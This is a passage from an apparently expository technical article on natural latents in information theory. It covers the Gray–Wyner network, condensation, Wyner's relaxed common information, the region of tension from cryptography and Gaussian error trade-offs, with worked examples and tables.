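minus a constant that does not depend on T. The first term is the stochastic redundancy error from X2, and the second is the mediation error with a weight of β − 1. The redundancy error from X1 is zero by construction. For β above 1, the bottleneck therefore finds the best approximate natural latent that anyone can make from X1, for a chosen balance between the two errors.

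In the noisy binary pair with p = 0.1, the strong data-processing inequality limits I(T;X2) to at most 0.64 times I(T;X1). A constant is therefore the best code until β exceeds 1/0.64, or about 1.56. At β = 2, where both errors count equally, the best code is a copy of X1 flipped with probability 0.054. Its redundancy error is 0.289 bits and its mediation error is 0.124 bits. The total is 0.413 bits, compared with 0.469 for X1 itself and 0.531 for a constant.

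The bottleneck still considers only latents made from one observable. The hidden bit that achieves Wyner's minimum depends on both observables, and its total stochastic error is 0.342 bits, lower than that of any code made from X1 alone. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* proposes measuring how far a pair is from having an exact natural latent by the smallest such total over all latents. Unlike M1, this measure has no simple construction, and the paper describes it as much harder to compute than K.

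## The Gray–Wyner network and condensation: separating shared from private information

In 1974, Robert Gray and Aaron Wyner described a communication network that can represent every latent for a pair of observables, including latents that depend on both. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends this accounting of shared and private information to many observables. It also addresses when two agents who do this accounting well must have matching latents.

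### Three messages for two receivers

An encoder receives a long sequence of draws of X1 and X2. One receiver has to rebuild the X1 sequence and the other the X2 sequence. The encoder sends one shared message to both receivers and one private message to each. R0 is the length of the shared message in bits per draw, and R1 and R2 are the lengths of the private messages. The *Gray–Wyner region* is the set of all triples (R0, R1, R2) for which both receivers can rebuild their sequences with a probability of error that shrinks to zero as the sequences grow.

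The rates of any scheme must satisfy three lower bounds. The first receiver rebuilds X1 from the shared message and its private message, so R0 + R1 is at least H(X1). Likewise, R0 + R2 is at least H(X2). The three messages determine both observables, so R0 + R1 + R2 is at least H(X1,X2).

Every latent Λ gives a point in the region:

R0 = I(X1,X2;Λ), R1 = H(X1|Λ), R2 = H(X2|Λ).

The shared message describes Λ, and each private message gives the remaining information about one observable. The region consists of these points and all points with rates at least as high. If Λ contains noise, the shared message can be shorter than H(Λ), because it only has to describe some value of Λ that fits the observables. For the hidden bit in the noisy binary pair, the encoder and the receivers can share a list of strings, as Wyner's two machines do. The encoder then sends the position of a string that differs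 from each observed sequence in about 5.3 per cent of places.

The chain rule gives the amount by which each point exceeds the three limits:

R0 + R1 + R2 = H(X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

R0 + R1 = H(X1) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

R0 + R2 = H(X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

The last terms are the mediation error and the two stochastic redundancy errors. If a latent fails to explain some of the dependence, the encoder must send that part twice, once to each receiver. When a latent has redundancy error, a receiver gets bits about the other receiver's observable. The Gray–Wyner region therefore also describes the errors that a latent can have.

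### Where K and C lie

If each receiver may get no more bits than its own observable needs, both stochastic redundancy errors are zero. By the double Markov property, the latent then carries at most K bits about the observables, and K is the highest shared rate. If instead the total rate must equal H(X1,X2), the mediation error is zero, and C is by definition the lowest shared rate. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić explain in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (2026) that K corresponds to the lowest *receive rate*, 2R0 + R1 + R2, which counts the shared message once for each receiver, and C to the lowest *transmit rate*, R0 + R1 + R2.

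For the noisy binary pair with p = 0.1, the two points are far apart. The table gives rates in bits per draw.

| Latent in the shared message | R0 | R1 | R2 | Total sent | First receiver gets | Second receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant (the K point) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden bit (the C point) | 0.873 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 1.469 | 1.171 | 1.171 |
| X1 | 1 | 0 | 0.469 | 1.469 | 1 | 1.469 |
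| None (the ideal point) | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1.469 | 1 | 1 |

If the shared message is empty, each receiver gets exactly the 1 bit it needs, but the encoder sends 0.531 bits more than necessary. Using the hidden bit for the shared message eliminates this excess, but each receiver then gets 0.171 bits more than it needs.

The last row would meet all three limits at once, with a shared rate equal to the mutual information, but no latent achieves it for this pair. K, the mutual information and C are equal exactly when a natural latent exists, so the K and C points coincide only in that case, at the ideal point. In the example of a shared bit with private noise, this point is (1, 1, 1), with S as the shared message and one noise bit as each private message.

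To trace the edge of the region between the two points, Gray and Wyner minimized a weighted sum of the rates. If the private messages have equal weight, the sum is βR0 + R1 + R2, with β between 1 and 2. Substituting the three equations above turns it into

(2 − β) × mediation error + (β − 1) × total stochastic redundancy error,

plus a constant that does not depend on the latent. At β = 1 only the mediation error counts, and at β = 2 only the redundancy errors do. Gray and Wyner were therefore already searching for approximate natural latents, with β setting the exchange rate between the errors. Unlike the information bottleneck, their search covers latents made from both observables, and de Andrade and colleagues cite Gray and Wyner's own warning that the problem is hard because the objective is neither convex nor concave.

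### Condensation: a latent for every group

Condensation lets an agent have several latents, each tied to a group of observables. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with the analogy of an information desk. A clerk keeps notebooks and tags each one with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks small whatever the visitor asks. If two answers rely on the same material, it should go in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both questions.

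In the formal version, the questions are the observables X1 to Xn, and the notebooks are latents YS, one for each non-empty group S of observables. Most of these latents can be constants. The only rule is that the latents whose groups include Xi must together determine Xi.

For a query about a set Q of observables, the *conditioned score* is the sum of

H(YS | all latents whose groups strictly contain S)

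over every group S that overlaps Q. The conditioning reflects the fact that whoever fetches a specialized notebook has also fetched the more general ones above it, and can use them to read it. The score is never below H(XQ), the entropy of the observables in the query, because the latents it counts determine those observables. We can call the difference the *gap*. A condensation is *perfect* if the gap is zero for every query.

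Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two equally likely words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". Together, the three words have 4 bits of entropy, 1 for the topic and 1 for each choice of word. The table compares three ways of storing them.

| Query | Entropy | Each word stored separately | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
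|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Tagging the topic with all three words gives a perfect condensation. If the agent leaves out the tag for word 1, it has to store the topic again inside word 1, and every query that includes word 1 and another word requires an extra bit.

### Two observables

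With two observables, a condensation has a shared latent Λ and two private latents. It is a Gray–Wyner network for a single draw, in which the shared message costs H(Λ) bits because there is no long sequence over which to save on noise. The cheapest private latents cost H(X1|Λ) and H(X2|Λ), and the gaps are then

- H(Λ|X1) for a query about X1
- H(Λ|X2) for a query about X2
- I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2) for a query about both.

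The first two gaps are the deterministic redundancy errors, and the third is the mediation error plus the noise in the latent. So if no gap exceeds ε, Λ is a natural latent with errors of at most ε. Conversely, a natural latent with errors of at most ε gives gaps of at most 2ε, since the noise cannot exceed either redundancy error. A pair has a perfect condensation if and only if it has an exact natural latent.

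The noisy binary pair has no exact perfect condensation, so one can fail to exist even with only two observables. With X1 as the shared latent, the gaps are 0, 0.469 and 0 bits. With the hidden bit as the shared latent, they are 0.298, 0.298 and 0.127 bits. Demski warns that a perfect condensation may not exist even approximately, which he attributes to interaction information, a three-variable extension of mutual information that can be negative.

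### When two condensations correspond

Suppose Alice has latents YS and Bob has latents ZS for the same observables. The theory compares whole stacks of latents. Alice's stack for S, written Y↑S, consists of all her latents whose groups contain every member of S, and Z↑S is the same for Bob. In the three-word example, the stack for word 1 contains the topic and the choice of word 1, and the stack for words 1 and 2 contains only the topic.

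If both condensations are perfect, Y↑S and Z↑S determine each other for every group S. Corresponding individual latents need not match, because a specialized latent may repeat information from the latents above it without worsening the conditioned score.

An approximate version follows from the theorem that a mediator determines every redund. If S has k observables and no gap in either condensation exceeds ε, then

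H(Y↑S | Z↑S) ≤ (2k − 1)ε.

The proof intersects Bob's stacks one observable at a time:

1. By the chain rule, Alice's score for the query Xi is at least H(Y↑i), the entropy of her whole stack for Xi. Her stack determines Xi, so her gap is at least H(Y↑i|Xi). For any Xi in S, Y↑S is part of that stack, so Xi determines Y↑S to within ε. Bob's stack Z↑i determines Xi, so it also determines Y↑S to within ε.
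2. Take the first two observables in S. The latents that Z↑1 and Z↑2 have in common are Z↑{1,2}. Bob's score for a query about both counts the rest of each stack separately, so any further dependence between the stacks adds to his gap. Hence I(Z↑1;Z↑2|Z↑{1,2}) is at most ε.
3. Now treat Z↑1 and Z↑2 as the observables, Z↑{1,2} as the mediator and Y↑S as the redund. The theorem gives H(Y↑S|Z↑{1,2}) ≤ ε + ε + ε.
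4. Each further observable in S adds one error of the first kind and one of the second, or 2ε.

For a pair, the bound is 3ε, the same as for two natural latents with errors of at most ε. The bound grows with the size of the group and is useful only if a single observable nearly determines every latent above it.

Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* is more flexible because it replaces single observables with patches, which are sets of observables large enough to approximately determine Alice's latent. Bob's latents that contribute to at least one observable in every patch then nearly determine Alice's latent. The error is the sum of the uncertainty about her latent that remains given each patch and the leftover dependence from each step where the proof intersects two families of Bob's latents.

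In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat defines an *almost perfect condensation* to make use of this freedom. It must meet three conditions:

- The number of latents is limited, which limits the number of intersections.
- Any large enough part of the observables to which a latent contributes determines that latent to within a small error.
- Two families of latents are nearly independent given the latents they share, provided each family includes everything above its members.

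His example has many dice with unknown biases, and each observable is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum reveals very little about either bias, so the bound based on single observables is useless. But many sums involving the same die together reveal its bias.

If the groups also differ by enough observables, Eisenstat expects the latents of two such condensations to match one to one. He says that such theorems are provable, but that the definition has varied and has no good reference yet. He also wants less artificial examples.

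Without that separation between groups, the correspondence is looser. Suppose Alice and Bob both describe a random walk by recording its position at a few coarse times and then at finer times in between, but they choose different times. Given each coarse position, the stretches of the walk on either side are independent, so both descriptions have the right structure. Yet no position in Alice's record equals one in Bob's, and she can only estimate each of hers from a few of his. Eisenstat asks whether anyone can prove more than this few-to-one relation.

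### What an efficient Bob adds

Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any mediator, and the abstract of their March 2025 draft describes the natural latent conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints". Condensation adds such a constraint by requiring Bob to store information efficiently.

The clearest gain is that translation works in both directions. In the shared bit with private noise, suppose Alice's shared latent is S and Bob's is X1. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but it does not determine his noise bit N1. Bob's condensation also has a 1-bit gap for a query about X2, because he has to read N1 to answer it. If he moves N1 to his private latent for X1, the gap closes and his shared latent becomes S. Requiring efficiency therefore rules out shared latents like Bob's original one, which made Alice's guarantee one-sided.

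Condensation can also represent information shared by only some of the observables when there are three or more. Let X1, X2 and X3 all contain a fair bit T, let X1 and X2 also contain a second fair bit A, and give each observable some private noise. No single latent is natural for all three, because any latent that each observable determines on its own must be a function of T, and T does not explain the dependence between X1 and X2 that comes from A. But there is a perfect condensation, with T tagged for all three observables and A tagged for the first two. Any other agent with a perfect condensation must have the same T and, given T, the same A.

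The three observables are independent given the pair (T, A), and any two of them determine the pair. A condensation always provides a latent of this weaker kind, made up of all the latents that contribute to more than one observable. This collection mediates among the observables and can still be recovered when any one of them is missing. It is a natural latent in the full sense when all the shared information is in the top latent, which contributes to every observable, as the topic does in the three-word example.

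Efficiency does not guarantee that Alice and Bob agree when a pair has no natural latent. In the noisy binary pair, Alice can use X1 as her shared latent and Bob can use X2. Their condensations have the same three gaps in a different order, so a score that gives X1 and X2 equal weight cannot favour either. Each agent still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other's shared latent. The bound allows this because ε is 0.469 and 3ε is more than the entropy of the bit. For two observables, then, requiring a perfect condensation from Bob strengthens Alice's guarantee for distributions where she already had one, but does not extend it to any others.

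The guarantee also depends on which questions an agent has to answer. Demski finds it artificial that visitors ask several questions at once and that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, though he notes that the results need these assumptions. With the pair, for example, a constant shared latent would score perfectly if visitors only ever asked about one observable, and X1 would score perfectly if they always asked about both. Only an agent who expects both kinds of query has a reason to separate shared from private information, and it's easy to imagine agents who expect only one. Demski also objects that the score counts retrieval but not computation.

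### Learned versions

Neural networks have been built to approximate both ends of the Gray–Wyner trade-off. The Gács–Körner variational autoencoder of 2023, designed to approximate the K end, encodes two related observations, such as two images, and is trained so that part of one code matches the corresponding part of the other. The matching part estimates what the observations have in common, and this estimate was checked on data with known common factors.

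De Andrade and colleagues built a codec whose shared rate can be targeted anywhere between K and C. Their motivating case is a camera whose images serve two tasks, such as detecting objects and labelling regions, where a device may need either task or both. Neural networks turn the input into a shared code and two private codes, and each task's decoder reads the shared code and its own private code. Training minimizes βR0 + R1 + R2 plus a penalty for errors on each task, using learned estimates of the rates. In experiments with pairs of tasks covering six vision benchmarks, the codec substantially reduced redundancy and consistently did better than coding the tasks independently.

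They also extend the inequality K ≤ C to lossy coding, where the receivers may make some errors. The gap between K and C can be even harder to close than in the exact case, because the shared part must separate cleanly from private information and from any common information that doesn't help with the tasks. They therefore expect a noticeable gap in practice, so they make β adjustable.

Both systems measure how well one trained model separates shared from private information, but neither tests whether a second, separately trained model would put the same information in its shared part.

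Kirchner came closer to such a test by computing condensation scores for features of small language models. He compared features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to find many rarely active directions in a network's internal activity, with those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. He turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent, tagged with the word positions it correlated with.

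On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the score of the true concepts. It also beat principal components on the openings of children's stories. But principal components did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. With only four yes-or-no latents, the sparse autoencoder used each one to recognize a single word, while each principal component divided the whole list into two rough groups and so conveyed more information.

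Kirchner says these results rank methods but do not test the correspondence theorem. He proposes testing it by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best features agree as the theorem predicts.

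## The trade-off between the two errors in approximate natural latents

When a pair of observables has no exact natural latent, any latent Alice chooses has some mediation error, some redundancy error or both. An identity that holds for every latent on every pair determines how reducing one error affects the other. In this section, "redundancy error" means the stochastic version, which excludes noise in the latent that is unrelated to the observables.

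### An identity that links the errors

The identity takes three steps:

1. By the chain rule, the information that Λ carries about both observables is I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1).
2. The chain rule also splits the information that Λ and X2 together give about X1, in either order: I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X1;Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ).
3. Solving each equation for its redundancy error and adding the results cancels I(X1;Λ).

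This leaves

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The last two terms sum to minus the dependence that the latent explains, so the total redundancy error is the information the latent carries about the observables minus the dependence it explains. For example, let Λ be N1⊕N2 in the shared bit with private noise. This latent carries 1 bit about the observables, but conditioning on it raises their dependence from 1 bit to 2. It therefore explains −1 bit of dependence, and its total redundancy error is 2 bits.

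If the mediator is exact, the last term is zero, so the total redundancy error is at least C − I, as shown earlier.

### Wyner's problem with an error allowance

Suppose that Alice allows a mediation error of up to δ. The *relaxed Wyner common information* is the least information that her latent can then carry about the observables:

Cδ(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;Λ), over all Λ such that I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ δ.

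*On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* traces this relaxation to Wyner's 1975 paper. The relaxed quantity equals the ordinary C at δ = 0 and falls to zero when δ reaches I(X1;X2), because a constant latent then satisfies the relaxed constraint.

By the identity, a latent that uses the whole allowance has a total redundancy error of at least

Cδ − I(X1;X2) + δ,

and the best latent attains this. Using less of the allowance cannot help. Redundancy errors are never negative, so Cδ is never below I(X1;X2) − δ, and the two are equal at δ = I(X1;X2), where both are zero. Since Cδ is also a convex function of δ, it must fall by at least one bit for every extra bit of allowance. The least total redundancy error therefore never rises as δ grows, and finding the whole trade-off is the same as solving Wyner's relaxed problem.

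*Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) reports that no explicit formula is known for most distributions, and that there is only a bound and a conjecture for the noisy binary pair.

As a reference point for the noisy binary pair, let Λ be a third fair bit. With probability 0.85 all three bits agree, and otherwise one bit, equally likely to be any of the three, differs from the other two. Any two bits then differ with probability 0.1, as X1 and X2 should. The three bits are interchangeable, so the mediation error and the two redundancy errors are equal, at 0.090 bits each. Wyner's hidden bit explains all the dependence but has redundancy errors of 0.171 bits each. Alice can cut those errors by nearly half by using Λ instead, but this leaves 17 per cent of the dependence unexplained.

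### The region of tension

Cryptographers studied the same three errors more than a decade before the theory of natural latents. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, assign each latent the triple

(I(Λ;X2|X1), I(Λ;X1|X2), I(X1;X2|Λ)).

These are the two stochastic redundancy errors and the mediation error. The *region of tension* of a pair is the set of all triples that some latent achieves, together with every triple at least as large as one of them in each coordinate. Their appendix contains the identity derived above. *Assisted Common Information with Applications to Secure Two-Party Computation* (2010), an earlier conference paper, introduced the region.

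For observables with finitely many values, the region contains (0, 0, 0) if and only if the pair has an exact natural latent. Any two of the errors can be zero at once, but the third may then have to be positive. If both redundancy errors are zero, the least mediation error is I(X1;X2) − K, as before. If the mediation error and the redundancy error from X1 are zero, the least redundancy error from X2 is H(M1|X2), where M1 is the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2. In both cases, a latent without noise attains the minimum.

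The region is also convex. Suppose Alice has two latents and flips an unrelated coin to decide which to use, recording the result in her latent. Each of her three errors is then the average of the corresponding errors of the two latents. This argument fails for deterministic errors, because they also include the coin's entropy.

The most useful property for approximate agreement is continuity. If two joint distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event), each attainable triple for one is attainable for the other after adding at most

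2h(ε) + ε log2(m)

to each error, where m is the larger of the numbers of values that X1 and X2 can take. For example, take the shared bit with private noise, and let the two copies of S disagree once in a thousand draws. K falls from 1 bit to zero. But the original pair had a latent with no errors, so the altered pair must have one whose errors are all at most 0.025 bits.

The log2(m) term makes the bound weak when a rare event involves a lot of information, as in the earlier example of a rare 5,000-bit string.

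Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran also give the errors an operational meaning by adding a helper to Gács and Körner's problem. The helper sees long sequences of both observables and sends each observer a private message so that the two observers can agree on a third sequence, which plays the role of the latent. The latent's redundancy errors are the message rates, in bits per draw, that make this agreement possible. Its mediation error is the dependence per draw that remains between the observables given the agreed sequence. If the message rates are zero, the observers can agree on at most K bits per draw.

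### How cryptographers use the region

Wang and colleagues arrived at the two-sided test through a cryptographic problem. Two parties who only exchange messages can securely generate a pair of variables only if the pair has an exact natural latent. Otherwise they also need copies of another correlated pair, and the problem is to find how many copies of the target pair they can make from each copy supplied.

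Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that no step of a secure protocol can remove a triple from the region of tension. For instance, if the first party computes a message from X1 and sends it to the second, adding the message to any latent increases none of the three errors. Therefore, if a protocol makes r copies of the target per copy of the supply, every triple in the supply's region must be r times some triple in the target's region, which limits r.

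Their main example is *oblivious transfer*, a basic tool for secure computation. One party holds two random bits. The other party receives one of them and knows which it is, but the first party does not. Suppose the supply is two transfers in opposite directions, each with L-bit strings instead of single bits, and the target is two transfers of single bits, also in opposite directions. An earlier bound that used only the points where the region meets the axes allowed (1 + L)/2 copies of the target for each copy of the supply, so it seemed as though longer strings might be more useful.

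A latent made of both choices and both transferred strings rules this out. It is an exact mediator, and its redundancy error is 1 bit from each side for any L, because each party lacks only the other's choice. Every exact mediator for the target has a total redundancy error of at least 2 bits, so 2r cannot exceed 2. The parties can therefore make at most one copy of the target from each copy of the supply, however long the strings are.

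### The Gaussian trade-off

For Gaussian pairs, the whole trade-off has a formula. Let X1 and X2 be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation ρ strictly between 0 and 1. Changing the sign of one observable reduces a negative correlation to this case.

The calculation of maximal correlation for noisy bits also works for Gaussian variables if we replace products of bits with Hermite polynomials, a standard family of uncorrelated polynomials. The polynomials of degree k have a correlation of ρ^k, so the maximal correlation of the pair is ρ. Since this is below 1, the only redund is a constant, and K = 0.

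As with the noisy binary pair, noise in the latent does not help, because any latent without redundancy error is independent of the observables.

The other two measures are

I(X1;X2) = ½ log2(1/(1 − ρ²)) and C(X1;X2) = ½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

and their difference simplifies to C − I = log2(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.9, I is 1.198 bits and C is 2.124 bits. An exact mediator therefore has a total redundancy error of at least 0.926 bits, and the best one has 0.463 bits from each observable.

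To leave some dependence unexplained, we can build the observables from a shared Gaussian latent and correlated noise:

X1 = σΛ + √(1 − σ²) N1 and X2 = σΛ + √(1 − σ²) N2.

Here Λ, N1 and N2 have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is independent of Λ. The two noise terms have correlation r, where r lies between 0 and ρ. Setting σ² = (ρ − r)/(1 − r) gives X1 and X2 correlation ρ.

Given Λ, the observables still have a correlation of r, so the mediation error is ½ log2(1/(1 − r²)). The latent carries

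½ log2((1 + ρ)(1 − r)/((1 − ρ)(1 + r)))

bits about the observables. When we substitute both expressions into the identity, most of the factors cancel. The total redundancy error is log2((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)), and by symmetry the error from each observable is

½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar proved in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* that no latent, Gaussian or not, does better. They showed that some Gaussian latent is always optimal, then found the best Gaussian latent. An easier argument uses a known inequality, (1 + ρ) I(X1,X2;Λ) ≥ I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ), but it gives only C ≥ I/ρ. At ρ = 0.9 that bound is 1.331 bits, which would allow a total redundancy error as low as 0.133 bits.

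The minimum applies to the sum of the two redundancy errors, so the larger error is always at least half that minimum. The table gives the best values for ρ = 0.9, in bits.

| Correlation left unexplained, r | Mediation error | Redundancy error per side | Information about the observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.463 | 2.124 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.394 | 1.979 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.274 | 1.677 |
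| 0.474 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 1.381 |
| 0.7 | 0.486 | 0.080 | 0.873 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0 | 0 |

The first small departure from exact mediation reduces the redundancy error most. In the second row, Alice leaves only 0.6 per cent of the dependence unexplained, and the redundancy error falls by 15 per cent. At the other end of the table, a latent that explains little of the dependence has a redundancy error per side of about one eighteenth of the amount it explains.

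The two errors are equal when r = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.474 here. No latent on this pair can have all three errors below 0.183 bits. At this point σ equals ρ, so the latent has the same correlation with each observable as they have with each other. It is the Gaussian counterpart of the three interchangeable bits. For any ρ, the smallest balanced error is

log2(1 + ρ) − ½ log2(1 + 2ρ),

which rises towards ½ log2(4/3), or about 0.208 bits, as ρ approaches 1.

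### Why a larger error can mean better agreement

The errors grow as the observables become more alike, but the dependence between the observables grows much faster, as the next table shows.

| ρ | I(X1;X2) | Redundancy error per side at exact mediation | Smallest balanced error | Balanced error as a share of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.085 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.463 | 0.183 | 15% |
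| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.496 | 0.205 | 7% |
| 0.9999 | 6.144 | 0.500 | 0.207 | 3% |

At ρ = 0.5, the best exact mediator has a redundancy error on each side that is larger than the mutual information. As ρ approaches 1, this error approaches half a bit while the mutual information grows without limit, so the error approaches zero as a fraction of the mutual information.

The half bit also concerns finer detail as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.99, an observer who sees only X1 knows the exact mediator to within a standard deviation of 0.1, and seeing X2 as well reduces this to 0.071. At ρ = 0.9999, the figures are 0.01 and 0.0071. In both cases X2 narrows the estimate by a factor of about √2, equivalent to half a bit, but at ρ = 0.9999 the estimate from X1 alone is already ten times as precise.

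Wentworth and Lorell designed their guarantees to tolerate approximation, so we can use these errors to bound how much information Alice's latent shares with Bob's. At ρ = 0.9999, her balanced latent carries 6.35 bits about the observables. If Bob's latent is an exact mediator, and the two latents are independent given the observables, his latent lacks at most 0.415 of those bits, so they share at least about 93 per cent of the information even though K is zero.

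When the correlation is strong, Alice has to leave about 1 bit of dependence unexplained to keep the redundancy error to 0.05 bits per side. That amount hardly changes as ρ approaches 1, while the total dependence keeps growing, so it too becomes a small fraction of the total.

At ρ = 1 the observables are identical, so X1 is an exact natural latent and all three errors drop to zero. This jump is consistent with the theorem that the region of tension is continuous, because the theorem assumes finitely many values and its bound grows with their number. If both observers round their readings to a fixed, finite set of values, the jump disappears, because the rounded readings almost always agree when ρ is close enough to 1 and the smallest possible errors then approach zero. The floor on the errors therefore depends on requiring the latent to account for arbitrarily fine detail in the observables.

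### The half bit in a biased die

The half-bit error also appears outside the Gaussian case. The bias of Carol's coin has a redundancy error of about half a bit from each large batch of flips. So does a die's unknown probability of landing on six, if we record only whether each roll is a six and start with a uniform prior over that probability.

An exact calculation shows how the error grows with the size of the batches.

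| Rolls in each batch | Redundancy error per side (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.423 |
| 100 | 0.489 |
| 1,000 | 0.499 |

With 1,000 rolls and a probability near one half, the missing half bit corresponds to the difference between standard errors of 0.016 and 0.011.

A six-sided die has five probabilities to estimate, since the sixth follows from the others. For large batches, each adds about half a bit to the redundancy error, so the error for the whole bias is about 2.5 bits per batch. The error therefore depends on both how many independent quantities the latent contains and how well each batch determines them.

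### Several features at once

Real observations usually have many features, some more strongly correlated than others. For two jointly Gaussian vectors, a linear change of coordinates called canonical correlation analysis produces pairs of variables that are independent of one another, with correlations ρ1, ρ2 and so on within the pairs. Sula and Gastpar prove that the relaxed common information of the vectors is the sum of the relaxed common information of each pair, with the allowed mediation error divided among the pairs to minimize that sum.

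If all the components have the same correlation, an equal division is best. All the errors and the mutual information then grow in proportion to the number of components. At ρ = 0.9, the smallest balanced error is 15 per cent of the mutual information, whether there is one component or a thousand. By contrast, taking more measurements of a single quantity raises ρ and reduces the relative error.

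When the correlations differ, the best latent leaves the same residual correlation r in every component whose correlation is above r. It carries no information about the other components, so it leaves all of their dependence unexplained. By the identity, this latent also has the least total redundancy error for its mediation error. The table shows this for three components with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The last three columns give the information, in bits, that the latent carries about each component.

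| r | Mediation error | Redundancy error per side | Component with ρ = 0.9 | Component with ρ = 0.6 | Component with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.991 | 2.124 | 1.000 | 0.447 |
| 0.3 | 0.204 | 0.424 | 1.677 | 0.553 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.712 | 0.124 | 1.124 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.588 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As Alice allows more mediation error, her latent loses the weakest component first, then the next weakest. *Introduction*, the first post in a series on Gaussian natural latents, makes the same claim. It describes r as a "waterline" and leaves the proof to later posts, but Sula and Gastpar had already published a proof of the underlying optimization as a theorem about relaxed common information.

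The post also predicts that, because correlations tend to weaken with distance, concepts shared by distant observers will lose components one at a time, in discrete phase transitions, instead of becoming blurred. Sula and Gastpar's theorem supports only part of this prediction. The number of components falls in whole steps, but the latent's information about each component shrinks smoothly to zero before that component is lost. The prediction also assumes that agents use latents close to the optimum, which the theorem does not address. The post treats the Gaussian case as a toy model and concedes that the world is not even approximately Gaussian.

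## Replacing a noisy latent by a function of the observables

Many of the latents that people use contain noise. Someone who knew every flip in both of Carol's batches still couldn't state the exact bias of her coin, and knowing both bits of the noisy binary pair doesn't determine Wyner's hidden bit. This matters for translation because the guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell published in September 2025 requires each observable to nearly determine Alice's latent. The stochastic version tolerates noise, but it assumes that the two agents' latents are independent given the observables, and it covers only what Alice's latent reveals about the observables.

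Alice could avoid both restrictions by replacing her noisy latent with a function of the observables. Suppose that in a cold enough room a mirror fogs and people get goose pimples. The temperature explains why the two go together, and once we have looked at the mirror, we learn little more about the temperature from people's skin. Neither observation determines the temperature in degrees. But if both happen below roughly the same threshold, either one nearly determines whether the temperature is below it. Whether the temperature is below the threshold is then a latent that explains their dependence almost as well as the temperature does.

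To compare a latent with its replacement, we can add up the three errors. The *total stochastic error* of Λ is

I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2),

and the *total deterministic error* replaces the last two terms with H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). The question is whether a small total of the first kind always implies that some function of the observables has a small total of the second kind.

### Why the exact case is easy

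The comparison of K, I and C showed that the component label G is a natural latent if the total stochastic error of Λ is zero. The double Markov property implies that Λ then contains no information about the observables beyond what G contains, so Alice loses only noise by switching from Λ to G.

When errors are allowed, she has to decide how much detail to discard. The bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit for two batches of 1,000 flips, but its deterministic error is infinite. The number of heads in the first batch has a total deterministic error of 6.09 bits, nearly all of it from fine detail that the second batch does not reproduce. The majority discards too much detail and has a total error of 3.00 bits. Reporting the proportion of heads in ten equal bands reduces the total to 1.44 bits, which is close to the stochastic total for the bias.

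How much detail the function should keep depends on the distribution, and the best choice can change abruptly. In the noisy binary pair, the best function is X1 when the flip probability is below 0.11 and a constant when it is above. One person looked for a general recipe for the replacement, using pairs like this as a test case, but could not find one that switched at the right point.

### The 2025 proof and its flaw

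In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε always implies a deterministic one with errors of roughly ε. They suggested that 2ε or 3ε would be good enough. In August they announced their own proof, with a bound of 9ε, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

The proof began by resampling the latent, which means replacing Λ with a new value, Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X1 alone. X2 adds no information about Λ′ once X1 is known, so one redundancy error, I(Λ′;X2|X1), is zero. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;X1|X2), is at most 9ε. The same claim would bound the mediation error, because the three stochastic conditions are symmetric in Λ, X1 and X2.

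The argument for 9ε ran as follows:

1. Reveal Λ with some small probability and otherwise show a blank. Every error shrinks in the same proportion, so it is enough to prove the inequality for tiny errors.
2. Each error is a relative entropy between the actual joint distribution and one that meets the condition exactly. For two distributions that nearly agree, the relative entropy is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is ordinary squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
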